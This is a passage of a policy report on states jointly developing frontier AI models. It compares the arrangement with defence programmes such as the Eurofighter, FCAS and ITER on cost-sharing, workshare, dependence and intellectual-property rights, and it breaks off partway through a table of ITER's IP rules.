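# Dependence and know-how transfer when states jointly develop strategic AI systems

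## What joint development means and what an AI system is made of

In joint development, two or more states pay for and design one system together. States have developed fighter aircraft, helicopters and scientific machines this way, and more recently governments and researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence. The usual motives are money and skill. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, describes states that pool their budgets to get equipment they lack the funds or industrial capability to develop alone. The partners are seldom equal. Often one state, the senior partner, controls the design or its key parts, and the junior partners rely on it. A junior partner may then be unable to repair, change or replace a system it helped pay for. This risk depends a good deal on which parts of the system the partners share and what a partner can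 do with each part.

### Joint development and its neighbours

Some official definitions of joint development are broader than others. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which directs American arms sales to other governments, defines co-development as cooperative design and development in two or more countries, with design and engineering among the shared tasks. The US procurement regulation *225.871-2 Definitions* uses a much broader term, "cooperative project", which requires a written agreement and joint management but can consist only of the United States acquiring an article from another NATO member. The narrower definition is more useful for studying dependence, because a state that pays but does no design work has only financed someone else's programme.

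The F-35 fighter is the standard modern example of joint development. DSCU's *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024), a chapter from the Pentagon's training textbook for arms-cooperation staff, places it among programmes whose members share cost, risk, benefits and management. Britain joined in 1995, early enough to help set the requirements and the design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), and seven more states joined later. The United States was the senior partner throughout, so the joint development was unequal. American officials look for partners with similar military needs and a reasonably strong scientific and industrial base, and DSCU sees little prospect of success without them.

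Poland's 2020 order for the same aircraft was a purchase, since Poland had no part in designing it. In government-to-government sales, the Pentagon normally offers major systems only after they have finished operational testing and been approved for full-rate production, so the design is settled before the buyer places an order.

Under licensed production, a company lets a foreign state or firm build the company's design. For example, American industry built the German company Rheinmetall's 120 mm gun under licence for the M1A1 tank. DSCA notes that when American firms grant the licence, the agreement generally caps the number of items and forbids their transfer to third countries.

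Co-production is a less consistent term. Hartley's *Licensed Manufacture, Co-production* reports how American aircraft firms distinguished it from licensed production. A licensee builds only for its own orders, while a co-producer also gets a share of the work on the supplier's orders and on sales to others. The F-16 fighter fits this definition well, since Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway made parts for American aircraft as well as for their own. American officials use the term more broadly. DSCA applies it to any programme that gives a foreign government or firm the "know-how" to manufacture or assemble, repair, maintain and operate a defence item. The US government's audit office used it in that sense in *F 5E Aircraft in Taiwan and M 16 Rifle in the Philippines*, where co-production ranges from assembling a few finished items to building up whole industries. The auditors expected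 it to make the buyer less dependent on foreign sellers in the long run by expanding its production base and technical skills. They may be right, but DSCA's list does not include design, and a country can become very good at building an aircraft without learning how to design the next one.

Joint research stops earlier than joint development, leaving the partners with knowledge but no common system. Through the Pentagon's Information Exchange Program, for instance, allied scientists exchange experimental data and techniques, but the program's rules bar them from sharing manufacturing information or technical data packages.

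The last neighbouring arrangement, subscription access, matters far more for AI than it ever did for weapons. The user sends requests over the internet to a model on the supplier's computers and receives answers. A ministry that pays for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini by the request is a subscriber, and it is left with nothing when the service ends. Arms buyers are better off, because Pentagon policy is to take reasonable steps to support the weapons it has sold for as long as the customer uses them, even after American forces have retired theirs. AI companies routinely withdraw old models, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can also restrict or degrade a service that is still running.

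These categories only partly carry over to AI, because a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, which leaves little to manufacture. Licensed production and co-production, in which aircraft partners set up factories and learned by making things, therefore have no close equivalent. A partner can still subscribe to a model, run a copy of one, or help design one, but each of these is a large step up from the one before.

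### What makes an AI system strategic

An AI system is strategic if having or losing it would noticeably change a state's security or its economic standing against other states. Some strategic systems are military, such as the software that guides a drone to its target, but many are not. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes a spectrum that begins with commercial cloud services, on which armed forces run their own AI systems, and continues through commercial language models that militaries adapt for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. The same model may be used to draft a company's contracts and to sort intercepted messages.

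That is why frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, belongs in the category even when a private company built it for office work. Abecassis and colleagues compare it with nuclear technology and cryptography, which governments also kept from foreigners on security grounds. They see frontier AI as broader in scope because it may also come to underpin much of ordinary economic activity.

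How much a state loses by lacking its own frontier model is disputed. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes a stark scenario in which the best systems confer a decisive economic and military lead, and any state that does not own one is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht also lists ways the scenario's premises could fail: models slightly behind the best may be good enough, Washington may be a tolerable supplier, or another technical approach may let latecomers catch up. Bego gives some weight to the first, arguing that competition could shift from building the most advanced models to spreading and applying cheaper ones, where smaller countries have a better chance. On either view, a system is strategic if the state relies on it for something important and could not quickly replace it.

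### The parts of a frontier system

Developers run training code on chips in data centres. The code passes an enormous body of training data (text, program code, images) through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. At this stage it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is a further round of training on worked examples, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results, which teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out work.

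The model's safeguards include refusals that developers train into its weights, as well as separate filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. Evaluations test what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. The last component is the staff, who know how all these parts fit together.

Partners could share or withhold each part separately, and the parts behave very differently in a partner's hands.

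| Part | Can a partner copy it? | Does it wear out or go out of date? | Does holding it teach how to make the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | No. The partner must buy or build more, and very few firms can make the chips. | Both. Hardware fails, and newer chips overtake it within a few years. | It teaches how to run a large computing site, and nothing about designing chips or models. |
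| Training data | Yes, cheaply, where law and secrecy allow. | It does not wear out, but it lacks recent events and new kinds of task. | Partly. It shows what went in, and less about why the developer chose it. |
| Training code and methods | Yes, though the judgement behind them travels slowly. | They can go out of date within months. | Yes, more than any other written part, if the holder has people able to follow them. |
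| Model weights | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost. | They do not wear out, but newer models soon overtake them. | Very little. The numbers do not show how the developer arrived at them. |
| Post-training | Yes, as far as its data and recipes go. | Developers must redo much of it for each new model. | It teaches how to adapt a model, and little about the main training run. |
| Safeguards | Filters and rules, yes. Trained-in refusals come with the weights. | They go out of date as attackers find ways round them. | It teaches how to protect a model, and little about how to build one. |
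| Evaluations | Yes, easily. | They lose value once models score near the top or the questions leak into training data. | Partly. They show what to aim for and leave open how to get there. |
| Staff | No. People can move, or teach others over years. | Skills go stale without practice, and people leave. | Yes. They are the ones who made the last one. |

The weights are the part of an AI system most worth stealing, but they are among the parts that teach a partner least. A partner would learn more from the methods and the people, and a developer can keep both while handing over a working model. AI companies take care to do this, and they rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, as Abecassis and colleagues observe, so a partner often has no published document to learn the method from. Most of the data that goes into a frontier model is already public, so data is less of an obstacle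 than it may seem. The expensive part is the material that experts have labelled and annotated, which companies usually produce themselves and don't share.

Chips are the hardest part to obtain, with about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power under American control in late 2025. But chips are not enough either. The same paper cites Meta, which had ample computing power and data yet still appeared to struggle to reach the frontier, in part because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. This is an outsider's reading of one company, and other explanations are possible, but it fits the general finding that much know-how is tacit, passed between people who work together and never written down.

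Partners also have an economic reason to share some rows more than others. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so six states can split the bill for one training run and each keep a complete copy, which they could not do with a single aircraft. They make no such saving on everyday use, because the cost of running the model rises with every user.

### Using, modifying and reproducing

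When a government talks of "having" an AI system, it is easy to confuse three abilities. Suppose a small state's coastguard uses a model that reads shipping reports and flags vessels that may be smuggling.

To use the model, the coastguard only needs to send it reports and read the answers, so a subscription is enough. A copy of the weights on the coastguard's own servers also works, and if the supplier withdraws, it keeps working for as long as the chips last.

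Then the smugglers start faking their position signals in a new way, and the model misses them. The coastguard wants to modify the model by training it further on its own records of recent seizures. For this it needs the weights, or a supplier willing to make the change. It also needs some computing power and a few people who understand post-training and can check that the new training has not damaged anything else, including the safeguards. Finally, it needs permission. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but the licence prohibits most military applications, so a navy with the same problem could have the weights and the skills it needs without the legal right to use the model.

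A few years later, the model is far behind what the smugglers can rent, and the supplier declines to provide its successor. The state would then have to reproduce the system, which means making a model of the newer standard with its own people and methods. That requires everything in the table. The old weights help a little, as a starting point or a source of practice data, but the state would still have to work out which data to collect, which experiments to run first, and what to do when a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars starts to go wrong.

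Each ability requires much more than the one before it, and a contract that grants the first may not cover the other two. Many states would be content with secure use and some freedom to modify the system, but only a state that can reproduce it can fully make up for the loss of its supplier.

### Export controls

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreigners. In the United States, the Arms Export Control Act governs military sales. A company needs a State Department licence to sell a weapon directly to a foreign buyer, and it also needs approval to export the manufacturing data if it wants to teach the buyer to build the weapon. The Commerce Department runs separate rules for goods with both civil and military uses, and in October 2022 it extended them to advanced AI chips bound for China. Washington also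 used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, which, on Leicht's account, cut off allies as a side effect of a domestic security decision. These laws still apply under a joint development agreement. Even when the partner company is willing and the contract is in order, a shipment, file transfer or engineer's visit may have to wait for a licence that the senior partner's government is free to refuse.

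### How much joint development of AI exists

Fully joint development of a frontier model by states is still mostly a proposal. Abecassis and colleagues, who favour the idea, acknowledged in November 2025 that it had no direct precedent. The closest since then is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its expected start as the second quarter of 2027.

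The EFAI laboratory is, for now, closer to joint research than to joint development. The seven states launching it are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. That equals roughly 11,400 chips running continuously, while each of the European Union's planned "gigafactories" is to hold more than 100,000. The founders have not yet settled the licences for the laboratory's models and weights or its first research programmes.

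Project Tapestry, a consortium that the AI Alliance (2026) launched with participants from India, Vietnam and elsewhere, aims more directly to train a frontier-level model across many sites while each participant keeps control of its own data and its own versions of the model. It too is at an early stage, and its members are mainly companies and research institutes. Other European schemes share a single row of the table. The "AI factories" mentioned in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* give time on supercomputers to researchers and start-ups, who decide for themselves what to build there.

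So most of the experience comes from weapons programmes, where states have argued for decades over money, work and rights, with results on record. These programmes are a better guide to how partners bargain than to how much time they have, because partners in a fighter aircraft can expect to use one design for thirty years or more, while a frontier model may be out of date before its sponsors agree on who may modify it.

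## Sharing cost, work and risk

### Why partners pool their money

States accept all this bargaining because designing a complex system costs about the same whether they build fifty units or five hundred. *Magnitude of the Cost Structure of Defence Research and Development Programmes* (2018), which outside researchers wrote for the European Commission, puts research and development for a European fighter at €12 billion to €15 billion, or 25 to 30 per cent of the aircraft's acquisition cost. For large surveillance drones, of which the EU states together need only about fifty, the share can reach 40 per cent.

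The American F-22 fighter shows how the cost of each aircraft can rise when a state buys fewer. In *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, Ron Smith reports an early plan to buy 648 aircraft for $88 billion and a 2009 estimate of $73.7 billion for only 184. The planned purchase shrank by 72 per cent but its total cost fell by only 16 per cent, so the average cost per aircraft roughly tripled, to $400 million. Technical problems may explain some of this increase, but much of the money went on design work that the United States had to pay for however few aircraft it bought.

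States save the most by sharing the cost of design. They save less on everyday use, because fuel, spare parts and crews cost more with every aircraft a state flies, and having a partner does not make them much cheaper. In *Maximising the Benefits of Defence Equipment Co-operation* (2001), Britain's National Audit Office describes cost-sharing as a much weaker motive once a weapon is in service. Some savings are still possible at that stage. Britain, the Netherlands, France and Belgium cut their costs by 20 per cent when they pooled spares for a naval engine.

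### The square root rule

Joint design adds costs because the partners have to agree on a specification, hold meetings, and find work for each other's firms. Defence economists estimate the total with a rule of thumb called the square root rule. If one state alone would spend C on development, n partners will together spend about C × √n, and each will pay about C ÷ √n if they share the cost equally. *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) traces the rule to a rough formula that a French official, Delpeche, devised in the 1970s. Keith Hartley and other economists have since studied how much the number of partners affects costs.

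If a state could develop a fighter alone for €10 billion, four states developing it together would spend €20 billion, because the total rises with the square root of the number of partners. Each would pay €5 billion, half the cost of developing the fighter alone. Developing four separate fighters would cost them €40 billion in total.

The benefit of adding partners shrinks quickly. A second partner cuts each state's bill from €10 billion to about €7.1 billion, while a fifth cuts it only from €5 billion to about €4.5 billion and adds another government that must agree to everything. Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* suggests merging Europe's two rival fighter programmes, so that six nations share the fixed costs instead of three. By the rule, each nation's bill would drop from 58 per cent of the cost of going alone to 41 per cent. That saving depends on six governments being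 able to work together, which has been very hard even for three.

Partners don't necessarily pay equal shares. In 1992, a British minister told Parliament that Britain would pay £2.7 billion of the Eurofighter's estimated £8.5 billion development cost, or about a third, under a four-nation programme (Hansard, *Fighter Aircraft*). If joint development doubles the total cost, a partner paying a third of it saves only about a third compared with going alone. A partner with a 13 per cent share would pay about a quarter of what it would cost to develop the fighter alone, though such a partner could seldom have done so.

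The best-known evidence for the rule comes from the National Audit Office, which found five programmes where British officials had costed both a joint project and a national alternative.

| Programme | Partners | Joint cost by the rule, as % of national cost | Joint cost as officials estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 200 | 196 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 173 | 179 |
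| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 173 | 161 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 141 | 143 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

The fit is remarkably close, perhaps too close. All five figures are estimates from when ministers approved the programme. The auditors acknowledged that nobody can check what the national alternatives would have cost, because none was built. The rule was also already known when officials made some of these estimates. If they used it, or something like it, to price the joint option, the table only reflects their assumptions and isn't evidence of what aircraft actually cost.

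Actual spending is harder to interpret. In 2001 the auditors attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun on joint development programmes to cooperation itself, which suggests that officials had already allowed for most of the extra cost of cooperating. The National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), however, reported that Britain's share of the cost of developing the Eurofighter, which the RAF calls the Typhoon, had more than doubled from the 1987 approval, to £6.7 billion. The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of a £3.5 billion cost increase largely to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and difficult technology. They did not separate the three, and Britain would have faced the difficult technology even if it had developed the aircraft alone.

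There is also a good argument that the penalty depends more on how partners organise themselves than on how many there are. The Commission's researchers expect a rationally managed joint programme to add only limited cost, and they find the worst overruns where no single company was in charge, as with the Eurofighter and the NH90 helicopter. *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market* (Bellais, 2023) reports that governments ordered 23 versions of the NH90, but it also lists joint programmes that went well, including the Storm Shadow missile. The square root rule is therefore a fair first guess at the cost of collaboration as European governments usually run it, but it may not hold for programmes organised differently.

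Under Delpeche's companion rule for time, a joint programme takes longer than a national one by a factor of the cube root of the number of partners, so four partners would need 59 per cent longer. The evidence for this is mixed. Across 36 joint British programmes, the National Audit Office found an average delay of 28 months, and project managers blamed 11 of those months on cooperation. But Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that development takes longer as the number of partners grows, although they had trouble getting good data. The findings could both be right if working with other countries delays a programme by about a year but each further partner adds little to the delay.

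### Ways of dividing the work

Most European governments want their own firms to receive work in proportion to what the government pays into a joint project, a principle known as juste retour, or fair return. The Eurofighter partners applied it strictly, requiring each state's share of the work to match its share of the cost and of the aircraft ordered. The shares were 37.5 per cent for Britain, 30 per cent for Germany, 19.5 per cent for Italy and 13 per cent for Spain. Italy makes the left wing, for example, and Spain makes the right one. A joint agency tallies the parts that cross borders and settles any imbalance in cash or extra work.

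The partners often put the percentage split of work ahead of price. Matthews and Al-Saadi describe how the partners turned down a much cheaper British bid for the flight control system, even though it met the technical requirements, because a consortium bid spread the work more evenly. Marconi was the only supplier with proven experience of another system, but it had to subcontract parts of that system abroad. When a foreign part failed its tests, Marconi had to send it back to the country that made it and then begin testing again.

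Bellais adds that governments choose the firms for political reasons, and may end up paying one firm to learn to do something that a firm elsewhere can already do. This is wasteful for the project, but the chance to learn may be a junior partner's main reason to join.

Juste retour also gives a state a reason to announce a large order, claim the work, and buy fewer aircraft later. The partners on the earlier Tornado aircraft corrected for this by adjusting work shares. When Germany cut its order by 98 aircraft, Britain's share rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent. Britain's Eurofighter order fell from 232 aircraft to 160 in 2009, but the work shares did not change.

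Equal shares are simpler, and in 2001 nearly half of Britain's joint programmes split development costs equally. States choose equal shares mainly for influence. Britain wanted 316 TRACER vehicles and the United States wanted at least 1,000, yet Britain paid half the cost of defining the project to have an equal say. Italy paid half the development cost of the EH101 helicopter, although Britain planned to buy more of them, because Italy mainly wanted the industrial work. Britain, Italy and Japan have extended equal sharing to ownership in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a rival fighter project.

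Partners can also pay in kind, by delivering finished parts instead of money. The largest example is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the other six about 9 per cent each, and the partners deliver about nine-tenths of the total as components. Europe and South Korea both make sections of the steel vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan make the giant magnets around it.

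The members like this system because their money stays at home and each of them learns to make something difficult. But building a reactor this way has been difficult. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion and switch the machine on in 2016. Estimates have since passed €20 billion, and nobody has an exact figure because each member pays its own factories in its own currency and need not publish what it spends. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some vessel sections did not match closely enough to weld, and that pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. A single contractor would also have had delays, because fusion is hard, but the project's managers could not simply move work on a late or faulty part from one member's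 factory to another's, as an ordinary customer might.

The opposite approach, "best athlete" selection, gives each job to the firm that is best at it, whatever its nationality. Partners like the idea less once they learn which firms would be chosen, because a state with weaker firms pays for work that goes elsewhere, and the strongest firm gets even stronger. The approach works most easily when one state can impose the result. Bellais makes this point about the F-35, whose partners accepted both the specification and the workshare that the United States set. France and Britain did something similar in missiles, but as equals. After a 2010 treaty, their joint company MBDA set up specialised centres in each country, so that each state gave up some abilities and relied on the other for them.

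One compromise is to balance the work over several programmes, so that a state that gets little from one gets more from the next. This requires partners to trust that there will be a next programme. Four European governments created the procurement agency OCCAR partly to balance work in this way.

The type of contract also affects who bears the risk. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs and adds a profit, so taxpayers bear the risk. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears it and will ask for a higher price in return. The table gives the usual distribution of risk, but a particular contract may change it.

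| Way of dividing work | Who pays for overruns? | What if a partner leaves? | Who bears a technical failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juste retour | Governments, roughly by share | The others must divide up its bill and its work | The country that made the part fixes it, and everyone waits |
| In kind | The member that promised the part, whatever it ends up costing | The project may lose its only maker of a part, even if the leaver still owes its share | The maker pays for repairs, and every member pays for the delay |
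| Equal shares | All equally, including those that will buy few units | The bill jumps. With two partners, it doubles for the one that stays | All equally, whoever caused it |
| Best athlete | The lead firm under a fixed price, governments under cost-plus | Little changes if the leaver only paid. If its firm led, the expertise goes too | The lead firm is clearly responsible, but hard to replace |

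A partner can badly damage a joint programme without leaving it. In 1993 Germany cut its order for the COBRA artillery radar from 28 to 5. This raised the cost of each radar by 25 per cent, more than any of the partners could afford, and the problem took 42 months to resolve. Agreements can make leaving expensive. When Britain decided not to buy the long-range TRIGAT missile, it kept paying towards development because a full withdrawal would have cost more. It is harder to hold a partner to its promise when it runs short of money. South Korea had to accept a much smaller contribution from Indonesia to the KF-21 fighter for this reason.

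### The FCAS fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was Europe's most ambitious attempt to have one company lead a joint project while still giving each country a fair share. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. They wanted a crewed fighter to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040, drones to fly beside it, and a "combat cloud", a network connecting aircraft, drones, satellites and sensors. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* gives the estimated cost as €80 billion to €100 billion.

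The companies divided the main roles in 2019. Under the terms reported in UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale, would lead on the fighter, and Airbus would lead on the drones and the combat cloud. They expected to fly a demonstrator in 2026. The division of roles was close to best-athlete selection, at least for the largest pieces, and was sensible in principle.

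The companies disagreed about what leading the project meant. After Spain joined, Airbus represented the industry of two of the three states, but Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, still insisted on effective control of the fighter. According to Večernji list's *Skupi projekt osuđen na propast*, which draws on reporting by Politico, Dassault went further in the summer of 2025 and wanted to choose the suppliers, divide up the design work and be the only company that dealt with the customers. Airbus would have been a subcontractor with a limited view of the design. It objected that this would turn a European aircraft into a French one backed by German and Spanish money.

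They also fought over intellectual property. The German broadcaster ZDF reported that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive technical information. Some of this was probably background IP, the intellectual property that a partner brings from its earlier work. Dassault held that it could build an entire fighter by itself, so it believed it would learn little from Airbus while sharing much of its own know-how. For Airbus, a share of the work would have been much less valuable without access to the technology.

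Early in 2026 the head of Airbus proposed building two separate versions of the aircraft, which made the quarrel worse. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron made a last attempt at compromise in March, but it also failed. On 8 June 2026 the German government announced that the two leaders had agreed to abandon the joint fighter. A German official told AFP that the network, the "actual core" of FCAS, would continue as a European system (*Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*). Macron confirmed in July that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped and that cooperation on the combat cloud would continue.

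Who was to blame is still disputed. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, told French and German parliamentarians in November that the companies had failed to agree and that governments were not responsible. The companies did fail to agree. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, also attributes the collapse to years of squabbling between Airbus and Dassault, which overrode politicians' goodwill.

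But Pistorius undercut his own defence when he added that the founders had paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. Governments should have settled those matters before they spent the money. Bellais had described the problem three years before the project ended. States that pick their national companies for political reasons find it hard to name one of them as chief designer, and no European state is strong enough to settle the argument by itself. The French and German governments also had some influence over the companies, since they were the main customers and each owned about a tenth of Airbus. The Élysée, the French president's office, attributed the decision to Berlin, saying that the German authorities had judged it impossible to put more pressure on the companies.

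The states also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could take off from an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, while Germany needed neither capability. They could not agree on the aircraft's weight either. LiFO's *Γαλλία και Γερμανία εγκαταλείπουν το σχέδιο για το ευρωπαϊκό μαχητικό του μέλλοντος* reports that Merz had publicly doubted whether Germany still needed a crewed fighter of this kind.

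The governments seem to have played a larger part in this than Pistorius acknowledged. They knew about the carrier and the nuclear role in 2017, and they let the companies agree on a leader in 2019 without specifying what the leader could decide alone. The companies' behaviour then made a difficult arrangement unworkable. The combat cloud survived, probably because each country can connect a different aircraft to a shared network, so the partners do not have to agree on one design for everything.

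The failure left the partners in very different positions. France is developing its own fighter with a company that already knew how to build one. German firms warned in June that a funding gap would cause an "irreversible" loss of the expertise they had gained. Germany has been considering buying F-35s, joining GCAP or backing a new project under Airbus, and Pistorius expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

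### What frontier AI costs

The case for pooling money is even stronger for a frontier model than for a fighter jet because a model is cheap to copy, but the total cost is less clear. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that the world's most expensive training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They expected the cost of the leading computing cluster, meaning the chips and buildings for such work, to rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period.

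By these figures, a frontier model costs less than a fighter. If the square root rule held, seven states could match the 2028 training run for about $17.5 billion in total, or $2.5 billion each, which several European governments could afford.

Spending in 2026 makes this look optimistic. When Anthropic updated its stock market filing in November, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. That averages around $105 billion a year, so one company has committed to spend roughly as much each year as FCAS was supposed to cost in total. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that purchase commitments, one category of these, rose from $55 billion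 at the end of 2025 to $314 billion.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the projections are for one training run and one cluster, while Anthropic's commitments also cover computing for its customers, who pay for it. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. These reports do not separate training from serving, so the projection for a single run may still be about right.

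It is a poor guide to what a group of states would have to spend, though, because a frontier developer pays for many experiments, some failed runs, and the next model before the last one has earned much. If only a quarter of Anthropic's average commitments went on research and training, that would still be over $26 billion a year, or nearly $4 billion for each of seven partners, before any added cost of working together. Abecassis and colleagues recognised that staying at the frontier costs far more than building one model, and thought no single middle-sized state could afford it. They hoped that the EU's commitments to AI computing, which they valued at a little over €20 billion, could support frontier development at scale, but one company will now spend about three times that amount in a year.

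The best reply to concerns about cost is that a model's quality doesn't depend on money alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for much less, through clever design and a narrower focus. Partners who would accept a model somewhat behind the best could aim for a much smaller budget. They would need to decide this early, because the choice determines how many partners they need.

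### Can partners divide a training run?

An aircraft divides naturally into parts, so once engineers agree where the wing meets the fuselage, two factories in different countries can work for years with only occasional contact. A model's weights have no such natural divisions. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a little of the data, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results before any of them takes the next step. This happens many thousands of times, so developers prefer to keep the chips close together on very fast connections.

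They can loosen this requirement. Large companies have spread single training runs over several of their own data centres. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes, so they need to communicate much less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines in America, Europe and Asia. That model was far smaller than the frontier models of the time, and partners would take a considerable risk by relying on the method for their main run.

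Even if splitting training across sites worked perfectly, it would be an odd workshare, because every site runs the same code on different data. A state that hosts a quarter of the chips does a quarter of the arithmetic and learns to run a data centre, whereas Spain learned to make a wing from its share of the work.

The work before and after the main run is much easier to divide. One partner could collect and clean text in its own languages, another could pay doctors or engineers to write worked examples, and others could test the model or adapt it for particular tasks. Partners could assign these jobs by merit, or share them evenly without much harm. But the people who choose the data need to see experimental results quickly, and people in seven laboratories who meet once a month will learn more slowly than people in one building.

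This suggests that the square root rule may overestimate the cost of AI hardware but be about right for everything else. Chips cost no more when seven states buy them together, provided that the states put them in one place. If each state insists on a data centre at home, they will bring back juste retour in its most expensive form. The states behind the planned European laboratory EFAI are considering contributing computing time rather than cash, which is similar to ITER's method. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, their 100 million processor-hours a year would be worth $200 million to $300 million, less than Anthropic spends on computing in three days. In-kind payment is less risky here than at ITER, because one hour on a chip is much like another and the partners can rent more if a member fails to deliver. It could still leave them short of money for salaries, where a shortage would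 do a research laboratory the most harm.

Responsibility for technical failure would also be harder to assign. If a training run goes wrong, there is no faulty part to send back to the country that made it, and the partners will have trouble agreeing whether the data, the code or the machines caused the failure. Sharing costs by fixed percentages, with a reserve for a second attempt, would therefore work better than making each member responsible for its own contribution.

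Delay may be a bigger danger than cost. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the Eurofighter partners can take up to two years to finalise a contract before work on an upgrade begins. Fighter pilots can wait that long for an upgrade if necessary, but on the projections above, the cost of the leading AI training run rises sixfold between 2026 and 2028. Partners who took two years to sign a contract would therefore need a new budget before buying any chips.

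## Rights to use, change and own the result

A state that has contributed its share of the money and work has no automatic right to the result. Its rights depend on the contract, and they vary with where the knowledge came from and what the state wants to do with it.

Background IP is what a partner brings to a project, and foreground IP is what the project creates. If a company with forty years' experience of radar designs a new one for a joint fighter, its old designs and test results are background and the new design is foreground. The new radar relies on both, so a partner with full rights to the foreground may still be unable to build or repair it. Companies guard their background closely because they use it in other products and because it keeps them ahead of their partners' firms. The FCAS companies fell out partly over access to background IP.

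Owning IP often matters less than having a licence, which is permission to use what someone else owns. Under a government-use licence, a state may use the IP for its own purposes, such as repairing its own aircraft, and can usually hire a company to do the work, but it may not sell the product commercially. In American defence contracts, when the government and the contractor have both paid to develop something, the government normally gets a licence like this for five years and unlimited rights after that.

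A state needs a separate permission, the right of third-party transfer, to sell or give the system to a non-partner. Partners can block the transfer by withholding this permission. Germany, for example, blocked a British sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for years, until January 2024.

The design authority is the body responsible for the design and empowered to approve changes to it. An air force that fits a new missile without the design authority's approval may be unable to show that the aircraft is still safe to fly. The air force could own the aircraft, hold a licence to every drawing, and still lack freedom of modification, meaning the right and practical ability to change the system without another partner's consent.

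### ITER's rules, clause by clause

The seven members of ITER, the fusion reactor in France, agreed on unusually thorough IP rules before they started building. The rules are in an annex to their 2006 treaty, and the full text appears in the US Department of Energy's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*.

The definitions in article 1 match the ones above, except that the members call foreground IP "generated" IP. Know-how and trade secrets count as IP only if they are documented. The rules therefore don't cover a welder's feel for thick steel, or much of what an experienced engineer would teach a colleague.

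Under article 2, every member must find out in good time what background its contractors will use, and must make its contracts with them consistent with the annex. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's parts, requires contractors to license their background to ITER and its members on request. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database in which the members' agencies and contractors declare both kinds of IP. Early declarations are useful because a company that could wait until the end would be tempted to list as background things the project had paid for.

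Article 3 allows any member to copy and translate publications for non-commercial use. Articles 4 to 6 set out who owns everything else and who may use it.

| Kind of IP | Owner | Use in other members' public fusion research | Use in other members' commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground from a member or its contractor | Whoever created it, under that member's law | Free licence, which the owner cannot revoke | Licence on terms at least as good as the owner gives anyone else |
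| Foreground from ITER's own staff, including staff on loan | The ITER Organization | Free licence, which ITER cannot revoke | Licence on terms at least as good as ITER gives anyone else |
| Background in a delivered part, apart from secrets | The original owner | Free licence, which the owner cannot revoke, if ITER needs the IP to build, run or repair the machine | The owner must try to supply the part or license the IP |
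| Background secrets in a delivered part | The original owner | The owner must try to sell either a licence or the finished part | The owner must try to supply the part or license the secret |

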